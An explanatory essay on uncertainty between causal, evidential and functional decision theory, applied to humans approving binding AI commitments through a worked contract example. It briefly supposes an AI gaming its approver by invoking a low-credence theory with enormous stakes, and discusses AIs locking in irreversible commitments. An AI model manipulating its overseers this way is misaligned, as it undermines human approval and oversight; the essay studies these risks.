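# Decision-theoretic uncertainty as a standard for approving AI commitments

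## Commitments, human approval and three decision theories

Decision-theoretic uncertainty is uncertainty about which theory of rational choice is correct. For about half a century, philosophers have disagreed over whether a rational person picks the act that will cause the best outcome or the act that would be the best news about the outcome. In most decisions these are the same act. The disagreement matters when someone must accept or refuse a binding plan that is a gain on one theory and a loss on the other. An AI system that needs human permission to commit to a plan could put a person in that position.

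Suppose two companies run copies of the same AI model. The copy at the first company asks its manager to approve a binding contract to release a dataset next year. Preparing the dataset would cost the first company $1,000, and the second company would gain $1 million from it. The second company is considering the same contract with the roles reversed. Neither company can see the other's answer before giving its own, and neither contract mentions the other. But both companies use the same written procedure and advice from the same model to decide, so whichever answer the first gives, the second gives the same one 99 times in 100.

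The manager's signature has no effect on what the second company does. The first company gets its $1 million if the second signs and nothing if it doesn't, and signing costs the first $1,000 in either case, so on one calculation the manager should refuse. The other calculation uses the chance that the second company has signed, given what the first does. That chance is 99% if the first signs, for an expected gain of $989,000, and 1% if it refuses, for an expected gain of $10,000. On this calculation, refusing lowers the expected gain by $979,000, so the manager should sign. The manager could learn everything about the dataset and the other company and still not know which calculation to use.

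### What a commitment is

A commitment is a binding limit on one's own later actions, such as a signed deal, a fixed policy or a successor built to follow set instructions. The standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, and the other driver knows it. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä uses this example to explain commitment mechanisms, then asks how AI systems might come to have better ones than people.

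One candidate is delegation, in which an AI deploys subagents bound to auditable instructions. DiGiovanni gives this example in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), a plan for research on ways of bargaining that leave no party worse off. It comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs. The AI would write the instructions, build a successor that has to follow them, let the other side inspect both, and hand over control. The successor would still have to follow the instructions if the first AI later changed its mind. Hardware could also make commitments binding. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that would let a user lock in a set of rules for a fixed time, so that even the user could not revoke them, and that could prove to other parties that the lock was in place.

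DiGiovanni also counts changes to an agent's values or decision theory as commitments, and a 2026 essay, *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, lists handing future decisions to a successor trained on a particular decision theory. A commitment can also be private. The essay mentions agents that might bind themselves this way because they expect similar agents to do the same. The dataset contract is close to a private commitment because nobody at the second company will see the signature in time to respond.

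Many commitments are irreversible by design, because a commitment that can be undone won't deter a rival. In DiGiovanni's example of how this can go wrong, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Verification takes time, so each finds out about the other's demand only after fixing its own. Each AI could include a promise to back down if the demands clash, but it may leave this clause out because it expects its rival to exploit it by demanding more. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the ability to make credible commitments as "dual-use" for reasons like these. An AI that can bind itself to erase private information is easier to trust than a person, who can't forget at will. But the ability to make binding commitments can also remove any recourse in a high-stakes situation, and it makes extortion easier.

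### Why a human might have to approve

The approver is the human, or group of humans, whose consent an AI needs before it makes a commitment. Developers already build approval steps into AI agents for less consequential actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which rules block dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person reviews the rest. Designers sort actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do. They can't send every action to a person, because people who see too many requests start clicking "approve" by reflex. A binding deal with large stakes is hard to undo and a mistake could do a lot of damage, so under this scheme a person should decide whether to approve it.

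In a talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the AI researcher John Schulman suggested a more demanding standard. AIs would ask for approval before any consequential action, and the human would have to understand the rationale, the drawbacks and the benefits. The AI might need to teach the person the background and even set a quiz. Schulman called the idea deeply flawed because it would slow things down, so there would be pressure to drop it, and because regulators might use it to keep AIs out of work they ought to be doing.

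The dataset contract raises a different problem. The manager could fully understand its terms and still not know whether it is a net gain or a net loss, because both the answer and the size of the gain or loss depend on which decision theory is used.

Leaving the question to the AI would not remove the difficulty. An AI has its own leanings about decision theory, and DiGiovanni treats such attitudes as ones that do not correct themselves. A system that misjudges the price of steel discovers its mistake when it loses money, but a system with the wrong decision theory may see exactly the results it expected and regard them as the best anyone could have done in the circumstances.

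### Causal and evidential decision theory

The two older theories, causal and evidential decision theory, both tell a person to maximise expected utility. An act's expected utility is calculated by multiplying the value U(O) of each possible outcome O by a probability and adding up the results. The theories differ over which probability to use. As *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, explains, causal decision theory uses the probability that the act causes the outcome, while evidential decision theory uses the probability of the outcome given that one performs the act.

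Causal decision theory (CDT): value of act A = Σ P(O would result if one did A) × U(O)

Evidential decision theory (EDT): value of act A = Σ P(O given that one does A) × U(O)

The two probabilities differ whenever an act is evidence of something it does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the simple example of someone who tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads. This is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, though the first toss has no influence on the second. The causal formula leaves the probability of anything the act cannot influence unchanged.

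Robert Nozick published the standard test case, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. A person can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor with a 99% success rate has already forecast the choice. She put $1 million in the opaque box if she forecast that the person would take only that box, and left it empty if she forecast that the person would take both. She has gone away by the time the person chooses.

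For EDT the choice is itself evidence about the forecast:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So a follower of EDT takes one box. Under CDT, the choice can't change whether the money is already in the opaque box. If p is the probability that the box is full, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes.

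The gaps of $979,000 on one side and $1,000 on the other are the same as in the dataset contract because the contract is a prisoner's dilemma between two parties who think alike. David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that such a dilemma is a Newcomb's problem for each party, with the other's choice in place of the prediction.

People who favour one box argue that one-boxers nearly always leave with $1 million and two-boxers almost never do. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that even a one-boxer who wins the million would have been $1,000 richer with both boxes. More decision theorists side with CDT, as MacAskill and colleagues note, but informed people still hold each view. The set-up is more realistic for machines than for people. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) observe that other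 agents can copy or inspect an AI's code and weights, so an AI may often deal with duplicates of itself or with something that predicts it well.

A commitment changes the problem if it is made early enough. If a follower of CDT is offered a device that forces her to take one box before the predictor makes her forecast, she will want it, because using it causes the predictor to fill the box. She will turn it down if it is offered after the forecast. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry accepts that cultivating a disposition to take one box can be rational even though taking one box is not. For an approver, this means that CDT's verdict on a commitment depends on when it is made and who can still react to it. If the second company could read the first company's contract before deciding, and would sign in response, CDT too would favour signing, because the first signature would cause the second.

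### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT). An agent that follows FDT chooses as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure.

FDT: value of act A = Σ P(O would result if one's decision procedure had the output A) × U(O)

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both work, so both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but it would be silly to imagine one giving a different answer while the other stayed the same, because both answers depend on the same sum. A good predictor in Newcomb's problem is like the second calculator. She has worked out what the person's decision procedure will do, so someone who imagines that procedure choosing both boxes should also imagine that the opaque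 box is probably empty. FDT therefore gives the same figures as EDT here, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

FDT and EDT favour signing the dataset contract for different reasons. A follower of FDT signs because the two companies run the same written procedure. If their answers were correlated but didn't come from shared reasoning, EDT would still count the correlation in favour of signing, but FDT would not.

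The weak point of FDT is the phrase "if one's decision procedure had the output A". A procedure with a fixed input has only one possible output, so any other output is logically impossible, and nobody has a worked-out account of what would follow from it. For Yudkowsky and Soares, perhaps the largest open problem for their theory is how to discover what depends on a procedure's output. According to MacDermott and colleagues, nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how someone using FDT would find out what they need to know to apply it. The dependence is easy to see in the dataset contract because the shared procedure is written down, but an approver will seldom have the procedure in writing.

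An agent following an "updateless" variant of these theories chooses a policy, meaning a rule for what to do after each possible observation, rather than a single act as in the ordinary versions. It rates the policy as if it had not yet observed anything, so it can give money away even when it already knows which situation it is in, because that policy looked best from the start.

### Where the theories part

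A second problem, the smoking lesion, counts against EDT. In an imaginary world smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also causes a fatal cancer in 99% of those who have it, compared with a rate of 1% among people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1 million. CDT favours smoking, because smoking has no effect on the cancer. On the textbook reading EDT favours abstaining, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. FDT agrees with CDT, because the lesion neither carries out nor predicts anybody's reasoning, so the correlation gives no reason to abstain.

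Defenders of EDT answer with the tickle defence, which holds that a person who notices her own craving already has the bad news, and lighting the cigarette adds nothing to it. Yudkowsky and Soares concede a good deal here, calling the problem "badly confused" and advising philosophers to abandon it, partly because nobody in a population of EDT followers would smoke and the correlation would vanish.

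The third case, Parfit's hitchhiker, most closely resembles a deal. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a lift in return for $1,000, which she can pay only after reaching the city, where the driver cannot enforce the promise. But the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the traveller, being left behind is as bad as losing $1 million. Once she is in the city, paying causes nothing good, and it is not good news either, because the rescue has already happened. CDT and EDT therefore both favour keeping the money. A traveller who can foresee that she will keep it cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves her in the desert. A follower of FDT pays, because the driver's decision depended on a forecast of that choice.

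| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain (textbook version) | Smoke |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay |

A different theory disagrees with the other two in each row, so an approver could not ignore one theory as the usual outlier. The entry for EDT on the smoking lesion is the least certain of the nine.

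In the hitchhiker case, a commitment can make the theories agree. Suppose the traveller could bind herself to pay while still in the desert, and the driver judges honest promises as accurately as lies. With the commitment, her expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. Without it, a follower of CDT or EDT has an expected loss of $990,000. Both theories therefore favour the binding promise, even though both oppose the payment when it falls due. Followers of FDT don't need the commitment, since they would pay anyway. An approver could easily approve the commitment in the desert, but would face disagreement between the theories if asked to authorise the payment in the city.

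### Two standards for an approver

The dataset contract has no such solution, because the second company decides before it learns of the signature. The manager needs a rule for cases where the theories still disagree, and there are two obvious candidates.

One approach is to weight each theory's verdict by its credence, the degree of belief from 0 to 1 that the theory is correct. MacAskill and colleagues use a version of this called meta expected value, which multiplies an option's value under each theory by the credence in that theory and adds the results. The other approach is an agreement rule, under which a commitment is approved only if every decision theory on a chosen list accepts it. With CDT on the list, the manager would refuse the contract over $1,000.

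Very little published work applies either standard to human approval of AI commitments. MacAskill and colleagues write about an altruistic person choosing her own acts, not about someone who must consent to a machine's acts. DiGiovanni discusses AI commitments and human approval together, but the concern there is that a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war might then leave no human to ask. How the human should decide when the theories conflict is a separate question. Using either standard for approval therefore means extending arguments that philosophers made for a different chooser. The dataset contract is a small extension of this sort, with invented payoffs and sums that follow from the definitions of the three theories.

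## Weighting each theory's verdict by credence

People who are unsure of a fact usually let both the odds and the stakes count. A homeowner insures against a fire that will probably never happen, because the fire would cost far more than the premium. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, extends this reasoning to uncertainty about decision theory itself. The rule he proposes, meta decision theory, is to choose the option with the highest meta expected value:

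Meta expected value of act A = Σ C(D) × V_D(A)

D stands for each decision theory in turn, C(D) is the person's credence in D, and V_D(A) is the value of act A according to D.

With two options and two theories that disagree, the rule comes down to one comparison. The stakes for a theory are the difference in value it assigns to the two options. Multiply each theory's stakes by the credence in it, and follow the theory with the larger product. In the dataset contract the stakes were $1,000 for CDT, which favours refusing, and $979,000 for EDT, which favours signing. Suppose the manager is 99% confident in CDT and gives EDT the remaining 1%:

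Case for refusing: 0.99 × $1,000 = $990

Case for signing: 0.01 × $979,000 = $9,790

So the manager should sign. The break-even credence in EDT is 1 in 980, or about 0.1%. MacAskill wasn't writing about human approval, but this threshold follows directly from his formula. The manager is then in the odd position of telling the board that refusing was almost certainly the rational choice but that signing was right anyway. The manager can give the same defence as the homeowner, that far more was at stake if the unlikely possibility turned out to be true.

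These calculations treat every dollar as equally valuable, and few people do. MacAskill is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 1% chance of $1 million. For someone with that preference, the stakes in Newcomb's problem are about 99 to 1 in favour of EDT, and the break-even credence rises to 1%. A manager would have to decide how much the company values a second $500,000 compared with the first before relying on any such threshold.

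### A million lives against a stick of gum

MacAskill's main evidence for the rule is a pair of cases with extreme stakes. MacAskill and colleagues retell them with doses of a cure for a fatal disease, where each dose saves one life. Both cases have an opaque box, a transparent box and a predictor who never errs.

In High-Stakes Predictor I, the transparent box holds a stick of gum. The opaque box holds a million doses if the predictor foresaw that the person would take only that box; otherwise it is empty. In High-Stakes Predictor II, the transparent box holds a million doses, and the opaque box holds another million doses and a stick of gum on the same condition.

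| Case | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| High-Stakes Predictor I | Take both, for a gain of one stick of gum | Take one, for a gain of about 1,000,000 lives |
| High-Stakes Predictor II | Take both, for a gain of 1,000,000 lives | Take one, for a gain of one stick of gum |

To put numbers on this, value the gum at a millionth of a life, which is generous. Someone with only 1% credence in EDT faces this comparison in the first case:

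Case for both boxes: 0.99 × 0.000001 lives = about 0.000001 lives

Case for one box: 0.01 × 1,000,000 lives = 10,000 lives

In the first case, any credence in EDT above about one in a trillion would be enough to favour taking one box. In the second case the figures are swapped, so someone with only 1% credence in CDT should take both boxes. MacAskill finds it clear that taking one box is right in the first case and taking both is right in the second. Neither theory alone gives both of these answers, because CDT favours taking both boxes in each case and EDT favours taking one.

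Nozick had already noticed the same pattern in Newcomb's problem. In *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, a pair of lectures from 1991, he varied the sum in the transparent box. He expected few people to take both boxes for an extra $1, even if they would do so for $1,000. He also expected few one-boxers to leave $900,000 behind, although with a 99% accurate predictor EDT favours one box until the visible sum reaches $980,000. MacAskill and colleagues report a similar result from their own experiment, in which people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher for EDT.

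Weighting could also explain why intuitions seem to favour EDT in some textbook cases and CDT in others. In the Psychopath Button, Paul can press a button that kills every psychopath. He would like a world without them and is almost sure he isn't one, but he is also confident that only a psychopath would press it. On the usual reading, CDT favours pressing, since pressing can't turn him into a psychopath, yet most people think he shouldn't. MacAskill puts the relative stakes at above 99 to 1 in favour of EDT in this case, and at about 10 to 1 in the smoking lesion. The break-even credence in EDT is therefore below 1% for the button and about 9% for the lesion. Someone with 5% credence in EDT would leave the button alone but would smoke, and many people find both answers natural.

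If this explanation is right, a strong feeling in favour of one box is poor evidence for EDT, because a 2% credence in EDT could produce it. MacAskill suggests a fairer test in which the transparent box holds $10 and the opaque box holds $20 or nothing, so that each theory has $10 at stake. He once called himself a "stark-raving one-boxer", but he feels almost no pull towards one box in this version. A manager who feels sure about a lopsided contract could also imagine it with equal stakes, to see how much of the feeling comes from the size of the sums.

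Some hold that uncertainty about decision theory should not affect a choice at all, and that people should do what the correct theory recommends whether or not they know which theory that is. MacAskill and colleagues reply with a thought experiment in which a book arrives by time machine from the year 10,000 and proves beyond doubt which theory is correct. The book costs $5, and ten lives may depend on the reader's next choice. According to CDT, buying the book and then following CDT is $5 worse than following CDT straight away, and the same goes for EDT. So if uncertainty should not affect the choice, nobody should buy the book, which seems reckless.

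They also describe a version of Newcomb's problem with $980,000 in the transparent box. EDT values taking one box and taking both equally, at $990,000, while CDT favours taking both by $980,000. Someone who is 90% sure of EDT would therefore lose nothing by EDT's standard if they took both. This second case is persuasive, but it supports only the modest claim that when one theory values the options equally, the choice should follow the theory that favours one of them. Letting large stakes under one theory outweigh a large credence in another requires further argument.

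### Doubt about theories and doubt about facts

Something else might explain why people switch when the stakes change. MacAskill outlined the theory in *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem* (2013), a forum post under the username wdmacaskill. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the two originators of FDT, replied that remaining doubt about whether the predictor is perfect would explain the second gum case just as well.

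The arithmetic supports his argument. In that case, after a wrong prediction, a person who takes both boxes saves two million lives and a person who takes one box saves nobody. If the gum is worth a millionth of a life, EDT itself favours both boxes when the error rate is above about one in two trillion, and nobody can really imagine being confident that a predictor's error rate is lower than that.

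*What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) raises a similar doubt about the original problem. Nozick stipulates that the choice can't affect what is in the opaque box, but a million dollars is a lot to bet on his word, particularly if the predictor might be a stage magician with a trapdoor. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they could rule out any such influence, and one box otherwise. On their account, people who change their answer with the stakes are unsure how the boxes work, and may have no doubts about decision theory.

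MacAskill replies that his judgments stay the same when ten thousand lives replace the gum. With those stakes, the rival explanation does need more factual doubt. In the first case, a follower of CDT would now take one box only if the chance that the choice affects the contents were above 1%. In the second, a follower of EDT would take both only if the predictor's error rate were above about 0.5%. But these are still small doubts to have about a story involving a flawless predictor, so the reply weakens the rival explanation without ruling it out. A better reply is his comparison between the lesion and the button, which doesn't depend on extreme stakes.

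The manager would need to address the two kinds of doubt differently. If there is a chance q that signing will cause the second company to sign, CDT values signing at q × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which is positive once q exceeds 0.1%. The possibility of a leak, or of a shared supplier mentioning the signature in time, could make q that large. CDT would then favour signing too, and the manager could defend the decision without taking a position on decision theory. Checking who might learn of a commitment, and when, is easier than settling a dispute that has lasted half a century, so it makes sense to do it first.

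### Credence or legitimate force

Nozick proposed a weighted sum well before MacAskill did, and called the result an act's decision-value:

Decision-value of act A = W_c × (value of A under CDT) + W_e × (value of A under EDT)

He first treated the weights as degrees of confidence. In his final view, both principles are legitimate, and each weight measures a principle's force rather than the chance that it is correct. On this view, even someone certain of every fact about rationality would go on using both.

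Nozick admitted that he had no theory of how large the weights should be, or of whether they should stay the same from one kind of decision to another. MacAskill argues that if the weights are credences, EDT gets 10% rather than 40% because that is how likely it is to be correct, and the two terms are added together because that is how anyone calculates an expectation. Nozick's view explains neither the size of the weights nor the addition. MacAskill also objects that it misdescribes a person who faces both gum cases at once. Such a person can sensibly hedge by picking a combination that CDT and EDT both reject, but on Nozick's view this isn't a hedge, because the combination is what the true theory recommends.

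These objections show that credences are easier to explain than Nozick's weights, but not that his view is false. The difference would matter a good deal to someone reviewing the manager's work, who could challenge a credence by asking for the evidence behind it. New arguments about decision theory can also change a credence, whereas a weight for legitimate force is closer to a statement of policy. If the manager gives EDT a weight of 0.3 and a colleague prefers 0.0005, they reach opposite decisions on the dataset contract, and Nozick has no method for settling which of them is wrong.

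Nozick's lectures also bear on requests to build a successor around a particular decision theory. He imagines pills that make a person consistently follow one theory. In a world full of Newcomb problems with large payoffs, CDT recommends the EDT pill, because followers of EDT will find more money in the boxes. In a world full of cases like the smoking lesion, EDT recommends the CDT pill, because a follower of EDT would keep giving up harmless pleasures. So an AI might ask permission to train its successor on EDT without believing that EDT is correct. The approver would need to consider which kinds of problems the successor is likely to face, as well as how credible the theory is.

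### Putting the theories on one scale

A weighted sum makes sense only if its terms are in the same units. This is a serious obstacle in ethics, where philosophers have considered a similar rule for people unsure which moral theory is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of killing one person to save five. A utilitarian counts a net gain of four lives, a strict opponent of killing counts a grave violation, and neither theory provides a way to convert the violation into a number of lives.

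CDT and EDT don't have this problem, or have much less of it. As MacAskill and colleagues argue, both theories take the person's own values as given. They differ only in the probabilities they apply to those values, so the manager's $1 million has the same value in both calculations.

The argument is harder to make when values have to be inferred from the person's preferences instead of being given in dollars or lives. Preferences between acts can't supply a common scale, because followers of CDT and EDT prefer different acts. MacAskill and colleagues use a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives values from preferences that hold on some supposition, such as preferring a walk if it is sunny to reading indoors if it rains. Causal and evidential supposition usually give different results, but they give the same result when the thing supposed is trivially true. Preferences on that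 one supposition are enough to fix the values for both theories.

This choice of scale doesn't guarantee that EDT will dominate. EDT can count correlations that CDT ignores, but whether they raise or lower its stakes depends on which correlations exist. MacAskill and colleagues give a case in which correlation lowers them. A donor can take $10,000 for charity from a transparent box, and an opaque box holds $20,000 if a 99% accurate predictor predicted that the donor would leave the first box behind. The stakes are $10,000 for CDT and $9,600 for EDT. The donor might also have an evil twin who always makes the same choice, with half the money at stake, and gives to a cause that cancels the donor's good dollar for dollar. The stakes would then stay at $10,000 for CDT but fall to $4,800 for EDT. They argue that in practice, a great many correlated agents would usually raise the stakes for EDT.

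An approver can use the weighting rule only because the theories share a scale. The manager can enter each theory's verdict in dollars, and an auditor can check the multiplication. But a theory with a tiny credence can still decide the outcome. Yudkowsky also raised this in his comment on MacAskill's 2013 post, suggesting that a rule which weighs many theories will be dominated by whichever one assigns the largest stakes. MacAskill answered that anyone troubled by this could cap value, both within each theory and in the rule that combines them. The cap would have to be set before the requests arrive, because otherwise an AI seeking approval could look for a theory with 0.01% credence and stakes large enough to outweigh the others.

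### What number to enter for FDT

If the manager gives FDT some credence, the sum needs a third term. The difficulty with this term is its probability. Its units are comparable with those of the other two terms. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT shares its account of value with the older theories, and all three theories give the same figures whenever an act is correlated only with things it causes.

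To calculate it, someone has to supply a map of everything that depends on the decision procedure's output. MacDermott and colleagues call this map a logical-causal model and note that it must include the agent's decision rule as a variable. CDT needs a map too. Causal theorists often use counterfactual statements, which *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes as notoriously difficult to interpret. Causal diagrams offer a clearer alternative, and Yudkowsky and Soares credit the computer scientist Judea Pearl with a convincing account of how to derive them from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares had no such account for logical dependence. They considered an operation that would suppose a logical statement true and update everything else to match, but could not see how to define it. Their formula therefore assumes the user already has the map.

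The dataset contract shows how much depends on the map. Let d be the amount by which the second company's chance of signing would fall if the shared procedure's output were "refuse" instead of "sign". FDT then values signing over refusing at:

d × $1,000,000 − $1,000

If the whole correlation comes from the shared procedure, d is 0.98 and the result is $979,000, the same as for EDT. If none of it does, d is 0 and FDT favours refusal by $1,000, as CDT does. The observed correlation of 99% is consistent with any value of d from 0 to 0.98.

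A rough estimate of d is sometimes enough. With 70% credence in CDT and 30% in FDT, signing is the better choice if d is above 0.33%, and d is surely higher than that when both companies follow the same written procedure. But if preparing the dataset cost $100,000 instead of $1,000, the manager should sign only if d is above one third, and nobody has a method for telling whether d is 0.2 or 0.5. A memo should therefore give the value of d at which the decision changes and the reasons for thinking the true value is higher or lower, because a single figure for "the value under FDT" would hide the estimate of d, which is the weakest step in the calculation.

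Yudkowsky and Soares see some grounds for optimism. People often notice when someone is predicting them and reason sensibly about it, and mathematicians think usefully about what would follow from statements that may turn out to be impossible. Such judgment may be enough for two companies with the same written procedure, but it helps much less with two neural networks that had overlapping training data.

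An approver who leaves FDT out is in effect giving it a credence of zero. In the hitchhiker case, only FDT favours paying the $1,000 once the traveller is in the city, and its stakes are $979,010 based on the earlier figures for the desert. With 1% credence in FDT, the weighted stakes are $9,790 for paying and $990 for keeping the money. Dropping FDT's term because it is hard to estimate would reverse the decision.

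### Following the most credible theory

A simpler rule, called My Favourite Theory, avoids most of this arithmetic. Under this rule, a person follows whichever theory has the highest credence and ignores the rest. The rule needs no common scale, and no figure for FDT unless FDT is the favourite. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended it in 2014 for uncertainty about morality.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises three objections, the first of which is that the rule can be reckless. The rule would let someone with 49% credence that an animal species matters morally do massive harm to its members for a trivial human benefit. The same problem arises for decision theory in the gum cases, where a person 51% sure of CDT would give up what EDT counts as a million lives for a stick of gum.

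The result also depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the manager has 40% credence in CDT, 35% in EDT and 25% in FDT. CDT is the favourite, so the manager refuses the contract, although 60% of the credence supports signing. Suppose the manager then learns that CDT has two versions, which differ only in cases unrelated to the contract, and gives each 20%. EDT becomes the favourite and the manager signs, even though neither the contract nor the manager's opinion of causal reasoning has changed. Meta expected value avoids this problem because two terms of 20% with the same value add up to one term of 40%.

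The third objection is that My Favourite Theory can recommend a sequence of acts that every moral theory the person takes seriously rates as worse than another available sequence. Gustafsson abandoned the rule in 2022 for this reason. An approver who handles many requests would have reason to worry, because a set of commitments could fail in this way even if each one looked defensible.

A variant adds up the credence of all the theories that favour each option and picks the option most likely to be right. Under this rule, the manager would sign in both versions of the example. But the variant also doesn't account for how much is at stake, so it gives no protection against the gum cases.

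### The regress

The arguments against My Favourite Theory are good, but they don't justify giving it zero credence. This is a problem for the weighting rule because, if uncertainty about decision theories calls for a rule to combine them, uncertainty about that rule seems to call for a second rule, and so on without end.

A causal version of the weighting rule uses the credences a person has now, while an evidential version uses her credences conditional on each act. In MacAskill's example, Sophie has 51% credence in EDT and 49% in CDT. Taking one box is worth 2 million lives on either theory, and taking both is worth 1 million under EDT and 3 million under CDT. She regards her behaviour as evidence about which theory is correct, so taking both boxes would lower her credence in EDT to 40%.

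Take one box, either version: 2 million

Take both, causal version: 0.51 × 1 million + 0.49 × 3 million = 1.98 million

Take both, evidential version: 0.40 × 1 million + 0.60 × 3 million = 2.2 million

The causal version favours taking one box, and the evidential version favours taking both. Such cases are rare, and an approver can avoid this one by fixing the credences before considering what to decide. Other disagreements between rules are harder to avoid.

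In MacAskill's most awkward example, the answer changes at every step. Sophie now has two rules for combining theories. She gives 18/23 credence to a risk-neutral rule, which maximises expected value, and 5/23 to a risk-averse rule. The risk-averse rule takes the square root of each option's advantage over the worst option before averaging, so large gains count for less. Under the risk-neutral rule, option A is better than B by 1 unit. Under the risk-averse rule, B is better than A by 4 units. She moves up a level and applies each rule to this disagreement:

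Risk-neutral: A scores 18/23 × 1 = 18/23, and B scores 5/23 × 4 = 20/23

Risk-averse: A scores 18/23 × √1 = 18/23, and B scores 5/23 × √4 = 10/23

The risk-neutral rule now favours B by 2/23, and the risk-averse rule favours A by 8/23, which is four times as much. This is the original disagreement with A and B swapped. Each further step up swaps them again, so the answer alternates for ever. The example assumes that a unit on the risk-neutral scale equals a unit on the square-root scale. This assumption is harder to defend than the shared scale for CDT and EDT, which differ only in their probabilities.

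MacAskill accepts that there is a regress but gives two reasons to deny that it is vicious. One is that the objection proves too much. If it is arbitrary to stop after allowing for uncertainty about decision theories, it is equally arbitrary to stop after allowing for uncertainty about the weather. The only stopping point that isn't arbitrary would be to ignore uncertainty altogether, which would mean giving up decision theory. This reply shows that the weighting rule is no more arbitrary than ordinary decision theory, but it doesn't tell an approver where to stop.

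His other reply does. The regress can end as soon as every rule a person takes seriously recommends the same option, and he expects this to happen in most cases. When the rules never agree, as with Sophie's alternating options, he thinks there is no fact about which option is most rational. In later work, MacAskill and colleagues were less confident, calling the regress a major challenge and assuming for the sake of argument that someone would solve it.

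The dataset contract illustrates the second reply. Suppose the manager has 60% credence in CDT and 40% in EDT. Meta expected value favours signing by $391,000. My Favourite Theory follows CDT and favours refusing, and it can be assigned CDT's stakes of $1,000. If the manager has 80% credence in meta expected value and 20% in My Favourite Theory, both methods favour signing at the next level. Weighting the two rules by credence favours signing by $312,600, and following the more credible rule also means signing.

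If those last two credences are swapped, the regress takes more levels to end. My Favourite Theory still favours refusing by $1,000 at every level, because it is now the more credible rule. The weighted sum favours signing by $77,400 at the next level, then by $14,680, then by $2,136. At the level after that, it favours refusing by $373, and the two rules agree. The regress ends in both versions, but with opposite answers. Two managers could hold identical views about CDT, EDT and the contract, and one would sign while the other refused, because they had different credences in the two rules. A manager's written justification would therefore have to include a credence in the weighting rule.

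## How correlated agents let a small credence decide

MacAskill and colleagues set the regress aside and argue that if people should weight theories by their stakes, an altruistic person should usually act as EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct. They call this argument the Evidentialist's Wager.

The argument has three premises. First, well-informed philosophers still disagree about decision theory, so nobody should be close to certain of CDT. Second, when far more is at stake on one theory, an agent should follow that theory unless her credence in it is very low. Third, the universe probably contains a great many people who reason much as she does and face similar choices, which raises the stakes for EDT and leaves them unchanged for CDT. The third premise is new, and the argument depends mostly on it.

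### Moral Newcomb

MacAskill and colleagues use a version of Newcomb's problem with doses of a cure instead of money. One box is sure to hold one dose, which saves one life. The other holds ten doses if a 99% reliable predictor forecast that the person would take only that box, and is otherwise empty. For EDT, the expected numbers of lives saved are:

One box: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9

Both boxes: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1

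So EDT has 8.8 lives at stake. CDT has one, because taking both boxes always saves one more life than taking one. For someone with 1% credence in EDT and 99% in CDT, the weighted comparison is:

Case for one box: 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives

Case for both boxes: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 lives

CDT prevails easily. For a tie, EDT's stakes would have to be 11.25 times as large, or 99 lives.

Now suppose other people face the same choice, so far away that nothing she does can reach them. On CDT, the chance that each of them takes one box is the same whatever she does, so their doses add the same number of lives to both of her options and cancel out. On EDT, her choice is evidence about theirs. Suppose each of them is one percentage point more likely to take one box if she does. A distant person who takes one box can expect to save 8.8 more lives than one who takes both, so each of them adds 0.01 × 8.8 =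 0.088 lives to the stakes for EDT. It takes 1,025 such people to add the 90.2 lives that raise the stakes from 8.8 to 99, and one more person tips the decision to one box.

The same sum gives a break-even credence for any number of people correlated at this level:

| Distant people with the same choice | Stakes for EDT | Break-even credence in EDT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 lives | 10.2% |
| 1,025 | 99 lives | 1% |
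| 1 million | about 88,000 lives | about 1 in 88,000 |
| 10 billion | about 880 million lives | about 1 in 880 million |

MacAskill and colleagues think these numbers are conservative. They cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that the Earth could sustain 10^16 more human lives, and his much larger figures for a future in which people settle space or live as software. If even one in a billion of the Earth-bound lives included a choice like Moral Newcomb, 10 million people would face one. They concede that it is a "thorny empirical matter" how many people will face such choices and how closely their reasoning will match anyone's today. But someone who rejects the Wager only because she doubts the numbers accepts that beliefs about people in the far future bear on which boxes to take now.

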